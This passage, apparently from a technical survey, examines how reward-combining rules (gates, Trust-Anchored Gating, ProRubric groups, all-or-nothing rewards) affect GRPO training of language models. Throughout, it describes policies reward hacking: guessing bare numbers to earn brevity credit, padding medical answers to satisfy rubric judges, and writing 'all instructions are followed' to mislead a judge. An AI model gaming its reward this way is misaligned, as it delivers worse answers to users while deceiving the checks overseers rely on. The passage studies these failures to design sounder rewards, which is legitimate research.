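The effect of a `Gate` depends heavily on its position. Another example in the tutorial puts the compile check inside a weighted sum, with 20% for compiling, 50% for tests and 30% for style. Failing the check then removes only the 20% for compiling, so code that doesn't compile and passes no tests can still get 0.3 for style, which is the kind of unearned credit a gate is supposed to prevent. To make style depend on compiling, the developer has to put the gate before the sum, inside `Sequential`.

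`Sequential` stops only when a score is exactly 0. This works for a compile check, which returns 0 or 1. But a language model judge may return 0.05 for a clear failure, and the sequence then continues unless a `Gate` with a threshold first changes that score to 0.

### Making an easy reward depend on a hard one

Gates are also useful when the child doesn't logically depend on the parent but is easier to learn. For example, an answer can be short whether or not it is correct, but brevity is worth less when the answer is wrong, and a model can learn to write short answers much faster than correct ones.

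*GDPO* documents this with DeepSeek-R1-7B, a small reasoning model, on mathematics problems. One reward was for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. Reducing the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often the model went over the limit. The model went over clearly more often only when the weight was reduced to 0.25, and even then not in every setting.

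The alternative was to give the length reward only when the answer was also correct. In general, an easy reward $r_k$ is set to zero unless a harder reward $r_l$ reaches a threshold $t$. This kept the model from optimizing for brevity at the start of training, and correctness dropped only slightly before recovering. After this change, lowering the weight of the length reward steadily increased the share of long answers, as expected.

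The gate reliably shifted the balance between accuracy and length, but its effect on accuracy depended on the training algorithm. With plain GRPO, it did little for accuracy overall. Accuracy on the AIME competition problems rose from 50.2% to 53.3%, and the share of answers over the length limit rose from 2.1% to 29.2%, but accuracy fell by about one point on three of the four other test sets. With the paper's own algorithm, which normalises each reward separately, AIME accuracy rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, and 12.3% of answers were over the limit.

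### Why an ungated sum drifts towards the easy reward

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, give a mathematical account of the problem. They consider a primary reward $R_P$, such as correctness, and an auxiliary reward $R_A$, such as brevity. Each is either 0 or 1. The policy chooses among three behaviours, with these chances of each outcome:

| Behaviour | Correct and short | Correct only | Short only | Neither |
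|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aim for brevity | η | 0 | 1 − η | 0 |
| Aim for correctness | η | (1 − η)ρ | 0 | (1 − η)(1 − ρ) |
| Aim for neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The compatibility η is the chance that one response earns both rewards. In the remaining cases, the success rate ρ is how often an attempt at a correct answer succeeds. The two aims differ in reliability only in that aiming for correctness sometimes produces nothing of value, while aiming for brevity always produces a short response.

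Now suppose the training reward is the average of $R_P$ and $R_A$, with η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9. Aiming for brevity earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. Aiming for correctness earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.81 × 0.5 = 0.505. Aiming for correctness earns less, even though it succeeds nine times out of ten, because aiming for brevity succeeds every time and the two criteria count equally.

The argument works for any symmetric rule, meaning one that gives the same reward whichever of the two is met. Write $f(R_P, R_A)$ for the combined reward. The advantage of aiming for brevity is then

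$$(1-\eta)(1-\rho)\,\big(f(1,0) - f(0,0)\big)$$

This is positive whenever η and ρ are both below 1 and meeting one reward is better than meeting none. By the first theorem, under these conditions GRPO eventually makes the policy aim for brevity all the time, whatever the policy did at the start, for any group size of at least two and any step size.

The proof has three main steps. First, with the other responses in the group held fixed, a response's GRPO advantage can only grow with its own reward. Second, one can pair the outcomes of the two behaviours so that the reward for brevity is never lower than the reward for correctness and is sometimes higher, which gives brevity a higher average advantage. Third, the probability of the behaviour that earns no reward falls towards zero, and brevity comes to dominate correctness.

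Early training can be misleading. Li and colleagues ran the model with η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, starting with a policy that aimed for brevity 5% of the time and correctness 45%. The policy first moved towards correctness, and brevity reached 99% only after about 10,000 steps. With other settings, brevity took a million steps to become dominant. The theorem describes the result of training for long enough, and a real run may stop well before then.

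If the developer values only correctness, the drift is harmful whenever ρ is above zero. If the developer also values brevity, the drift is harmful only when ρ times the true value of correctness exceeds the true value of brevity. A short failure may therefore be the better choice on a task that the model almost never solves.

### The gate that reverses the drift

The remedy of Li and colleagues is Trust-Anchored Gating. It makes one reward the anchor, which plays the part of the parent, and counts the others only when the anchor is met:

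$$f = R_{\text{anchor}} \times \frac{1 + \sum_k \lambda_k R_k}{1 + \sum_k \lambda_k}$$

The sums run over the auxiliary rewards, and each $\lambda_k$ sets how much an auxiliary reward adds. Suppose correctness is the anchor, brevity is the only auxiliary reward, and $\lambda = 1$. A wrong answer then gets 0 whatever its length, a correct long answer gets 0.5, and a correct short answer gets 1.

In the earlier example, aiming for correctness still earns 0.505, but aiming for brevity now earns 0.10 instead of 0.55. By the second theorem, GRPO now ends up aiming for correctness from any starting point, for every positive λ, as long as η is below 1 and correct answers are possible. A response that is short but incorrect has the lowest reward in its group, so its advantage is never positive.

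For two rewards and λ = 1, this is the same rule as the conditioned reward in *GDPO*. Adding a correctness reward to a length reward that requires correctness gives 0, 1 or 2 instead of 0, 0.5 or 1, and GRPO's normalisation removes the factor of two. Li and colleagues add the proof and a much harsher test.

That test gave one reward for a correct answer to a hard mathematics problem and the other for a response of fewer than 200 tokens. The policy was Qwen3-4B, trained for 500 steps. The measure is pass@4, the chance that at least one of four answers is correct. The table's middle columns give the reward each rule assigns to a response.

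| Rule | Short only | Correct only | Both | pass@4 | Mean length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness alone | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.634 | 310 |
| Average of the two | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.220 | 9 |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.213 | 9 |
| Minimum of the two | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.219 | 9 |
| Trust-Anchored Gating | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.581 | 175 |

Under the three rules in the middle, the policy stopped reasoning and wrote only a guessed number in the answer format. Four other published ways of combining rewards did no better, with pass@4 between 0.203 and 0.222. The gate kept most of the accuracy of training on correctness alone and made responses 44% shorter.

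The collapse is far more severe than the drop in accuracy in *GDPO*, which also added the rewards without a gate. The length limits probably explain most of the difference. DeepSeek-R1-7B already solved most of its easier problems within 4,000 tokens, so a response often earned both rewards. By contrast, only a fifth of Qwen3-4B's responses had fewer than 200 tokens after training on correctness alone.

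The gate also lowered pass@4 by about five points, and shorter answers came with a larger loss on two Llama models. Both reached an accuracy of 0.766 when trained on correctness alone, but 0.657 and 0.627 with the gate. Some models trained with ungated rules came close to that by reasoning briefly instead of guessing.

The gate also did not stop the policy from writing short wrong answers. With the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, 39% of responses were short and wrong after gated training, compared with about 7% after training on correctness alone. The gate gives no reward for wrong answers, whether short or long, so a policy that has learned to be brief on problems it can solve has no incentive to write more on the others.

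The size of λ made little difference. When Li and colleagues raised it from 0.25 to 4 with Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy stayed between 0.254 and 0.282, below the 0.310 from training on correctness alone.

### Why a small weight doesn't replace the gate

The collapse in the table results from GRPO's division by the standard deviation, even though the weights of 0.9 and 0.1 reward correctness nine times as much as shortness. If all eight responses to a hard prompt are wrong and two of them are short, the short ones get a reward of 0.1 and the others get 0. After normalisation, the short responses have an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58. These advantages would be the same with a weight of 0.001 instead of 0.1.

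The weight matters only in groups that contain at least one correct response, and such groups are rare on hard prompts. Li and colleagues calculated how large the auxiliary weight can be, relative to the primary one, if no response can earn both rewards. When attempts at a correct answer succeed 70% of the time, a relative weight of up to 0.88 is safe. At 30%, the limit is 0.21 if the policy starts out favouring correctness. If it starts out favouring brevity, none of the weights they tried was safe, even one a thousandth of the primary weight. A training set contains prompts of every difficulty, so one weight can't suit them all.

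A small weight on the auxiliary reward does work in some cases. In a second experiment, the auxiliary reward was for negative answers, an artificial flaw that helps on only about 5% of the problems. With Qwen3-4B, a weight of 0.9 on correctness and 0.1 on the auxiliary reward gave a pass@4 of 0.616, close to the 0.634 for correctness alone. With Qwen3-1.7B, the same weights led to negative answers almost every time, as did every other weighting tested. A developer would have to test which weights are safe for each model.

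The model predicts that any relative weight below ρ is safe without the division by the standard deviation. Li and colleagues did not test a small weight this way. They switched the division off only in runs with equal weights, where pass@4 still fell to 0.212.

### Why the minimum rule fails

The minimum of two yes-or-no rewards is 1 only if the response earns both. Like the gate, it gives no reward for a short wrong answer. The first theorem doesn't apply to it, since earning one reward is no better than earning none. Yet pass@4 with the minimum fell to 0.219, as low as with the average.

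The two rules differ on the correct long answer, which gets 0.5 under the gate but 0 under the minimum rule, the same as a wrong answer. In the two-channel model, aiming for brevity and aiming for correctness both earn η under the minimum rule, so training does not favor correctness over brevity.

Real training can even favour guessing. The minimum rule rewards only responses that are both correct and short. When Qwen3-4B had been trained on correctness alone, 11.8% of its responses met both criteria, and most of its careful solutions were too long. Bare guesses under the minimum rule met both criteria 20.5% of the time.

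But the gate reached 33.2% on the same measure, so the minimum rule also fell short on its own objective. A policy that learns to solve problems first and shortens its solutions later ends up with more answers that are both correct and short. The minimum rule gives no reward for the first step, whereas the gate increases the reward at each step.

All-or-nothing credit makes more sense when the parts have no value on their own, as with the steps of a clinical protocol in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. A correct solution, however, still has value when it is long.

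### Choosing the parent

A gate on the wrong reward would do harm. If correctness counted only when the answer was short, a bare guess would earn something every time and a long correct solution nothing. In mathematics the choice is obvious, but Li and colleagues wanted a method that doesn't need to know what each reward means. It takes four steps:

1. Train a copy of the original model on each reward separately, for 300 steps.
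2. Let each copy answer 256 prompts that it didn't see in training.
3. Measure how unusual these answers are for the original model.
4. Make the reward whose copy has changed least the anchor, discard the copies, and start the real training from the original model.

The idea is that a reward open to shortcuts pulls the model towards behaviour that it almost never showed before, such as answering every question with the same number. Learning to solve problems changes it less. The measure in step 3 is the reverse KL divergence per token:

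$$\text{drift}_k = \frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_k \,\|\, \pi_0)}{\text{mean response length}}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the original model and $\pi_k$ is the copy trained on reward $k$. The divergence measures how much more probable the copy's own text is, on average, under the copy than under the original.

The method measures drift on text from the trained model because the original model almost never produces the new behaviour, so its text gives little sign of the change. For Qwen3-4B, the drift was 4.18 for brevity and 1.01 for correctness. On the original model's text, the values were 0.15 and 0.68, which would have made brevity the anchor. Using the trained model's text, the method picked correctness in all eight combinations of Qwen model and task.

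The method can still choose the wrong anchor. In the two-channel model, the drift of a fully trained copy is the negative logarithm of how often the original model showed the behaviour. If the original model took a shortcut once in a thousand responses and aimed for correctness once in ten, the drifts are 6.9 and 2.3, and correctness becomes the anchor because it has the lower drift. If the shortcut was more common than correctness, the shortcut becomes the anchor. Li and colleagues acknowledge that low drift doesn't guarantee agreement with what the developer wants.

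This method would be hard to use with rubrics. It trains a copy of the model on a single reward, so that reward must apply to every prompt, but medical rubrics have different criteria for each conversation. The parent criterion can instead come from a rubric's "essential" labels or from a dependency graph like GEAR's.

### From two rewards to a rubric

The experiments with Trust-Anchored Gating are simpler than rubric training. The auxiliary rewards are synthetic, and no developer would want at least one of them, the bonus for negative answers. The anchor is always a correct answer or a program that passes its tests, so software can check it. By contrast, a judge that reads a medical answer makes mistakes, and each mistake about the parent criterion also changes the credit for every criterion that depends on it.

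The proofs cover two yes-or-no rewards and follow the average update, leaving out the randomness of real training. The experiments also tested three rewards, with correctness as the parent and brevity and negative answers as its children. Gated training of Qwen3-4B reached an accuracy of 0.452, compared with 0.503 when only correctness was rewarded and 0.018 when the three rewards were simply added. Neither the proofs nor the experiments cover rubrics with several parents, or with chains in which a child is itself a parent.

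If the parent's score can lie between 0 and 1, the formula is no longer a hard gate unless it has a threshold, because it shrinks the children's credit in proportion to the parent's score. In the potassium example, suppose A is the anchor and λ is 0.75 for B, 0.5 for C and 0.25 for D, which preserves the original proportions of the weights. The reply then gets 0.2 × 2.35 / 2.5, or about 0.19, whereas a veto with a threshold of 0.5 would give it 0.

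## Counting a group of criteria only when all of them hold

A complete group is a set of criteria that earns its combined weight when the response meets all of them, and nothing otherwise. Unlike a gate, it doesn't require anyone to decide which criterion is the parent. ProRubric, the method in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, uses complete groups for clinical questions, where a weighted sum caused serious problems.

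### A higher score and a worse answer

The study first trained Qwen3-4B with an ordinary weighted-sum reward, using GRPO for 300 steps on medical prompts from RubricHub, a large collection of machine-written rubrics. It then scored the model on HealthBench in two ways. Coverage is the score on the criteria written for each conversation, which published work usually reports. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria that practising clinicians wrote and that were never used in training. These criteria measure whether the response gets the decision right for this user, for example whether it states an emergency referral clearly.

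Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. With the larger Qwen3-8B, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. Most of the decline came early. In a rerun that saved checkpoints, the 4B policy's appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps.

The trained policy wrote about four times as much as the untrained one, averaging 11,700 characters compared with 3,000. It replied to the message "My baby has a fever" with 10,890 characters and failed both physician criteria for the case. Under one of them, a response fails if its emergency referral is so wordy that it distracts the user from seeking care.

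The same judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, produced both scores, so a difference between judges can't explain why one rose and the other fell. On HealthBench's test of judges, it agreed with physicians almost as well as physicians agreed with each other (0.62 against 0.65). Two judges also compared pairs of answers without a rubric. After excluding ties and inconsistent verdicts, the study found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model's answer in 66% of the medical pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 94%.

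A developer who looks only at coverage would miss all this. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), for instance, describes a medical model trained partly with rubric rewards. The model's score on HealthBench Hard, not adjusted for length, rose from 22.95 to 41.87. Its results on four multiple-choice medical tests held steady or improved slightly, but such tests can't measure whether a consultation makes the decision hard to find.

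### A fixed price per criterion

If the policy meets criterion $i$ with probability $p_i$, the expected reward under a weighted sum is the sum of $w_i p_i$ divided by the total positive weight. Raising $p_i$ by 0.1 therefore adds the same amount however hard the criterion is and whatever else the response contains. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* concludes that a policy trained this way does best by targeting the easiest criteria.

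One can check for this incentive before training. The study edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical questions in ways that mimic the trained policy, and recorded how the reward changed on a scale of 0 to 100. Naming a relevant item without analysing it added 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, less than the 1.1-point change from paraphrasing alone. Recommending an unnecessary high-risk test did not lower it, because no criterion penalized doing so. An answer that dropped its most important recommendation but mentioned one more item could therefore score about six points higher.

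### What a complete group pays

ProRubric sorts the criteria of a rubric into $K$ groups $I_1, \dots, I_K$. Let $q_i$ be 1 if the response complies with criterion $i$, meaning that it meets a desired criterion or avoids a fault, and 0 otherwise. The reward is

$$\tilde R = \frac{\sum_k \tilde w_k \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i}{\sum_k \tilde w_k}, \qquad \tilde w_k = \sum_{i \in I_k} |w_i|$$

The product is 1 only if the response complies with every criterion in the group. The group's weight is the sum of its members' weights, ignoring their signs.

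In the potassium example, A (the reading of the blood level) and B (the conclusion from it) form one natural group, and C (the muscle strain) and D (the compresses) form another. With a cut-off of 0.5, the example reply fails A and passes the rest. {A, B} therefore scores none of its 7 points and {C, D} scores all 3, so the reward is 0.3. The weighted sum of the same verdicts is 0.6. The table adds the other three answers, with the group-normalised advantage in brackets.

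| Response | Weighted sum of verdicts | Complete groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The example reply | 0.6 (+0.34) | 0.3 (−0.27) |
| 2. Meets all four criteria | 1.0 (+1.42) | 1.0 (+1.63) |
| 3. Strain and compresses only | 0.3 (−0.47) | 0.3 (−0.27) |
| 4. Blames low potassium | 0 (−1.28) | 0 (−1.09) |

Training would now discourage the example reply instead of encouraging it. But the reply gets no more reward than an answer that ignores the question about potassium.

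Grouping also treats a one-way dependence as mutual. A reply that says the level is normal but draws no conclusion keeps the 4 points for A under a hard gate on B, but loses them under grouping. Withholding partial credit is right for the parts of a prescription, but too strict for a prerequisite that is useful by itself.

The formula changes how much the policy gains by improving on one criterion. If the policy meets each criterion independently of the others, and $W$ is the total weight of all groups, the gain is

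$$\frac{\partial\,(\text{expected reward})}{\partial p_i} = \frac{\tilde w_k}{W} \times \prod_{j \in I_k,\; j \neq i} p_j$$

Improving on one criterion raises the expected reward in proportion to the chance that the rest of its group holds. The policy therefore gains almost nothing from meeting isolated criteria and a lot from meeting the last missing one in a group. Suppose a group has four criteria, each with 10% of the total weight, and the policy raises its chance of meeting one of them by 0.1. Under a weighted sum, the expected reward grows by 0.01. If the group counts only when all four hold, the expected reward grows by about 0.001 when the policy meets each of the other three 30% of the time, and by about 0.029 when it meets each of them 90% of the time.

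Real criteria are not independent, so the numbers would change, but a fragment would still add almost nothing to the reward if its group almost always failed.

### From 32 criteria to four groups

Before training starts, the language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro sorts each prompt's criteria once into two to five groups, with every criterion in exactly one group. It rewrites each group as a short paragraph.

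One training prompt comes from a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its original rubric has 32 criteria with a total weight of 233. ProRubric turns them into four groups:

- recognising an emergency (weight 59)
- explaining the possible causes (118)
- describing the examinations to expect (36)
- communicating clearly (20)

Each paragraph ends with a failure clause, a sentence listing conditions that each make the group fail regardless of what else the response contains. The first group's clause applies if the response doesn't recommend urgent medical evaluation, presents the situation as non-urgent, or omits the advice not to eat or drink. A response that sends the user straight to hospital but omits this advice loses a quarter of the total reward. A program checks that each criterion appears exactly once and that the weights are positive, but it can't check whether a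 failure clause makes medical sense.

The clauses are meant for faults that no criterion mentions. Their effect shows up in the edited answers:

| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Groups with the original wording | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name an item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Add an unnecessary high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
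| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Grouping alone removes the reward for naming an item, and ProRubric heavily penalizes the unnecessary test. Deleting the key recommendation still lowers all three rewards only slightly. A likely reason is that the untrained model rarely completes a group, and removing a part from a group that already fails doesn't lower the reward.

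During training, the judge combines the criteria itself. It reads each paragraph of criteria and returns one yes or no for the whole group, so it has to notice when a part is missing, and judges often don't. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) reports 53,447 cases in which a training judge gave credit and three stronger models unanimously refused it. In about a third of them, the criterion required two things and the judge accepted a response with only one. The weaker of the two training judges made about seven times as many errors as the stronger one, but the proportions of each kind of error were nearly the same. Merging eight criteria into one paragraph gives a judge more chances to overlook a missing part.

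### Which changes restored appropriateness

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained the 4B policy on many variants of the reward, with three runs for each of those in the table.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
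| Groups with the original wording | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric with partial credit per group | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric with one single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

To test whether length was the problem, the token limit was halved. This made the answers 42% shorter but barely changed their appropriateness, because the policy had learned to include the wrong material however much space it had.

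Changing the weights didn't help either. This variant still gave credit for each criterion separately, but it tripled the weight of critical criteria, ignored criteria that concerned formatting or repeated another criterion, and took off points for unnecessary tests.

Regrouping the criteria without rewording them raised appropriateness by 8.9 points, about a third of what was lost during training. In medicine, the simplest alternative matched ProRubric without using groups. This was the implicit aggregation of Gunjal and colleagues, which gives one overall score for the unchanged list of criteria. With the 8B policy, it reached 47.6, compared with 45.8 for ProRubric and 29.5 for the weighted sum.

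The study also tried adding the KL penalty. With the weighted sum, a strong penalty restored appropriateness to 49.3, but coverage ended at 28.4, so the policy had learned little. With a penalty a quarter as strong, ProRubric reached 48.0 on appropriateness and 30.5 on coverage, in answers of about 4,900 characters, while the weighted sum reached only 27.9 and 27.7. For a developer who cares about both measures, ProRubric with this weaker penalty may be better than ProRubric without one.

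### Partial credit does as well

One variant in the table used a softer rule. The judge scored each group from 0 to 3 instead of answering yes or no, and the training code divided the score by 3. Appropriateness was 36.3, compared with 36.8 for the yes-or-no version, and coverage was 35.1, compared with 35.0. Both differences are far smaller than the spread between training runs, so *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* does not claim that all-or-nothing credit is the better rule.

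In all the rewards that worked, the judge also reads related criteria together instead of scoring each one separately and adding up the scores. Depending on the reward, it then returns a yes or no, a grade or one overall rating. All-or-nothing credit is not enough to make a reward safe. The minimum rule is all-or-nothing credit for a group of two criteria, and it made a policy stop reasoning in the brevity experiments.

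Merging the whole rubric into a single group also gave about the same appropriateness as ProRubric, but coverage was 1.5 points lower. Under this rule, about two thirds of the sampled groups of responses gave no training signal, so the policy had fewer chances to learn.

### Where grouping stops helping

ProRubric's 36.8 is still far below the untrained model's 54.1. ProRubric adds up the groups, so a response that fails one can make up for it with others, and extra material still raises the reward. Its answers grew to 9,800 characters. Judges without a rubric disagreed on whether the training had helped. Among decided pairs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 33% and GPT-5.6-luna in 80%.

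The comparison with the untrained model is a little unfair, because its short, cautious answers miss most of the coverage criteria. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers, is a harder comparison for ProRubric. RubricHub supplies such answers, each the best of six by rubric score. A 4B model trained on them reached 66.3 on appropriateness and matched ProRubric on HealthBench coverage. But at 8B, fine-tuning lowered the score on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, from 42.9 to 31.0, whereas training with ProRubric on science raised it to 50.0.

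Outside medicine, the study measured appropriateness with four general criteria, such as answering the main request first and avoiding repetition. Training on the weighted sum lowered the appropriateness score by 11.2 points in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing.

In dialogue, grouping the original criteria recovered the whole loss in the one run reported. In science, grouping recovered only 2.6 points, compared with at most 3.2 for one overall score and an average of 7.5 over three runs for ProRubric. The science criteria require actual work, such as deriving a threshold energy, so merely naming an item left the reward unchanged in 195 of 300 edited answers. Adding correct but unrequested material still earned 10.8 points, and the policy learned to do that instead.

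It isn't clear whether the subject or the rubric explains the difference. The science rubrics have 7.5 criteria per question on average, some with negative weights, while the other rubrics have 27 to 32, all with positive weights. The judges also disagreed on science. Among decided pairs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro almost always chose the policy trained on the weighted sum, while GPT-5.6-luna chose the untrained model in 90% of them.

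The weighted sum has an advantage on tasks that reward breadth. On ResearchQA, which measures how completely an answer covers a research question, the policy trained with the weighted sum scored 62.9 and ProRubric scored 61.1. ProRubric sometimes left out rare methods that the weighted-sum policy listed.

### All-or-nothing rewards for following instructions

Treating the whole rubric as one group makes the most sense when a user gives several instructions and expects the model to follow all of them. In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 4 Maverick on such prompts with three rewards. The all-or-nothing reward is 1 if the response meets every criterion and 0 otherwise. The fractional reward is the share of criteria met, and the hybrid is the average of the two.

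On He and colleagues' benchmark, the untrained model scored 51.4. Training raised the score to 58.1 with the all-or-nothing reward, 55.7 with the hybrid and 53.6 with the fractional one. The benchmark counts a response only if it meets every criterion, so the all-or-nothing reward trains for what the benchmark measures. They mention this as a likely reason that it did best. They also suspect that the fractional reward passes on more of the judge's errors on single criteria.

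The hybrid's scores in the benchmark's three categories average 52.8, not 55.7, which would put it below the fractional reward. Compared with the all-or-nothing reward, the fractional reward scored 8 points higher on instructions carried over from earlier turns but almost 17 points lower on complex single-turn prompts. He and colleagues call the comparison preliminary.

*Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) repeated the comparison with three smaller models on four benchmarks. Using the stricter score where a benchmark has two, the all-or-nothing reward gave better results than the fractional reward in nine of twelve comparisons. With Qwen3-4B, each reward did better on two benchmarks. The largest gaps were with Llama3.2-3B, whose training on the fractional reward became unstable. Its score on IFEval, a test of instructions that a program can check, fell from 70.6 to 68.2 with the fractional reward and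 rose to 76.2 with the all-or-nothing reward.

The stricter reward had little effect on partial success. The average share of criteria met in AdvancedIF differed by no more than 0.4 points between the two rewards for any of the three models.

An all-or-nothing reward also falls to zero when a response fails any added criterion. In early experiments by He and colleagues, the model wrote remarks such as "all instructions are followed", which misled the judge. The researchers added one criterion against such artefacts and another against cut-off endings, and the problem went away.

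### Is the combining rule to blame, or the rubric?

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the loss of appropriateness to the weighted sum. Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar reversal a few months earlier but explained it differently. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical rubrics from RubricHub, using a strong judge that agreed with their panel of three frontier models on 92% of criteria. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts without it.

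The panel also rated the answers without the rubric, from 1 to 7 on several qualities. Completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to what the rubrics reward. Criteria that reward the presence of something carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria against errors or unwanted content only 8.6%. Listing the facts an answer should contain is easier than listing all the ways it can mislead or ramble. Over training, the share of presence criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of criteria against errors or unwanted content that it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%.

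They call this evidence correlational. They ran each configuration only once and did not test the effect of changing the rubrics. They also repeated the analysis on HealthBench, where criteria against faults carry 22.5% of the weight, and found a milder decline, with the overall rating falling by 0.24 points instead of 1.02. They consider this consistent with HealthBench's better balance. But the panel gave those ratings without seeing a rubric, and the policy had trained on the RubricHub rubrics in both cases, so the balance of HealthBench's criteria can't explain the milder decline. The answers also grew less on HealthBench, to 1.7 times their original length instead of 2.8 times.

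Mahmoud and colleagues used a weighted sum in every run, so their results can't separate the effect of the rubric from that of the rule for combining its criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* separates them by changing the rule while keeping the criteria word for word. Grouping the criteria recovered a third of the loss, and using one overall score recovered nearly 40%. This shows that the rule matters, but it leaves most of the loss unexplained.

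*From Structure to Validity* (2026) seems to support the other side, though it tested evaluation, not training. With the criteria and verdicts held fixed, it compared several ways of weighting the verdicts and adding them up through a hierarchy. None gave a consistent improvement, and the paper concludes that the design of the criteria matters more. In training, a rule that ranks ordinary answers well enough can still reward the unusual answers that a policy finds after hundreds of updates. Still, changing the weights didn't help in the medical training runs either.

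An additional experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives the best evidence that incomplete rubrics also matter. It added one fixed criterion to every rubric, requiring the response to answer the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. With the weighted sum, appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2, nearly as much as from grouping. With ProRubric, it rose from 36.8 to 43.1, and with one overall score from 36.7 to 44.1. Coverage did not fall. Grouping and the added criterion therefore work largely independently of each other, as expected if both explanations are partly right. The size of the gain is uncertain, though, because the added criterion requires nearly the same thing as the physician criteria that measure appropriateness.

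## How hard gates lose the learning signal and get exploited

Hard gates and complete groups stop a response from earning credit it doesn't deserve, but they give many different responses the same reward, often zero, which can leave the policy with nothing to learn from. They also make a large part of the reward depend on a single verdict, so a mistake by the judge distorts the reward more and the policy gains more by exploiting it.

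### Silent groups

GRPO learns from differences within a group of responses. Suppose a veto sets the reward to zero unless a response meets the parent criterion, and a share $g$ of the policy's responses to a prompt do so. The $n$ responses in a group are independent samples, so the chance that all of them get zero is

$$(1-g)^n$$

With a pass rate of 5% and groups of eight, all eight responses fail in 66% of groups, and the policy learns nothing from the reward in those groups. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) calls prompts with such groups "zero-variance prompts".

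| Pass rate | 4 responses | 8 responses | 16 responses | 64 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 5% | 81% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 20% | 41% | 17% | 3% | under 0.1% |

These percentages come from the formula, but silent groups also occur in practice. *What Training Data Teaches RL Memory Agents* (2026) reports an extreme case with groups of four. The reward for exactly matching the reference answer stayed at zero for several hundred steps, and the policy earned only a small reward for formatting. Replacing the exact match with partial credit for shared words fixed this by step 5, when the average task reward was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.03.

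An average pass rate can hide the extent of the problem. If half of the prompts have a pass rate of 10% and the other half are never passed, the average is still 5%, but 72% of groups of eight provide no learning signal, compared with 66% when every prompt has a pass rate of 5%.

A gate that zeroes only the child criterion rarely gives every answer in a group the same reward, which would leave no learning signal. Suppose the judge gives yes-or-no verdicts and all eight answers to the potassium question fail A, so B earns nothing. If each answer has a 50% chance of meeting each of C and D, and D counts only with C, the reward can be 0, 0.2 or 0.3. The chance that all eight rewards are equal is about 0.4%.

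But an update from such a group can teach the policy only about muscle strains and compresses. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, this update is about as large as one that teaches the policy to read the blood level. The child gate is better than the veto here only if the extra advice is worth having on its own.

If the judge returns probabilities, the child gate also lets the policy learn to come closer to meeting A, because an answer that scores 0.4 on A gets more reward than one that scores 0.1. A veto with a threshold of 0.5 gives both answers zero.

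*EP-GRPO* (2026) lists several remedies for silent groups. DAPO discards them and samples new ones, MT-GRPO shifts training effort between tasks, and RL-ZVP calculates advantages from the policy's uncertainty about each token, even when all the rewards are equal. Resampling can require many extra responses. With groups of eight, it takes three groups on average to get one usable group at a pass rate of 5%, and about thirteen at 1%. None of these methods can identify which of eight failed responses came closest to meeting the parent criterion, because the veto has removed that information from the reward.

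### When a single response passes

If one response in a group passes the veto and all the others get zero, the whole update depends on that response. In a group of eight, its advantage is $\sqrt{7}$, or +2.65, and the others get −0.38 each, regardless of the size of its reward. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) describes the same effect for rewards of +1 and −1, where a lone success gets disproportionately high weight.

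This is useful if the response really meets the parent criterion, because training then strongly reinforces a rare success. But the judge may have passed the response by mistake. Suppose the policy never meets the criterion on some prompt, and the judge wrongly passes 5% of its responses. A perfect judge would fail them all, so the prompt would give no learning signal. Instead, 34% of groups of eight contain at least one false pass, which the policy learns to imitate.

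Even when the policy sometimes succeeds, false passes can make up a large share of all passes. If 5% of responses meet the criterion and the judge is wrong 5% of the time in each direction, true passes and false passes each make up 4.75% of all responses, so half of the responses that get any reward don't meet the criterion.

Many judges are less accurate than that. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several with the majority vote of three frontier models on medical criteria:

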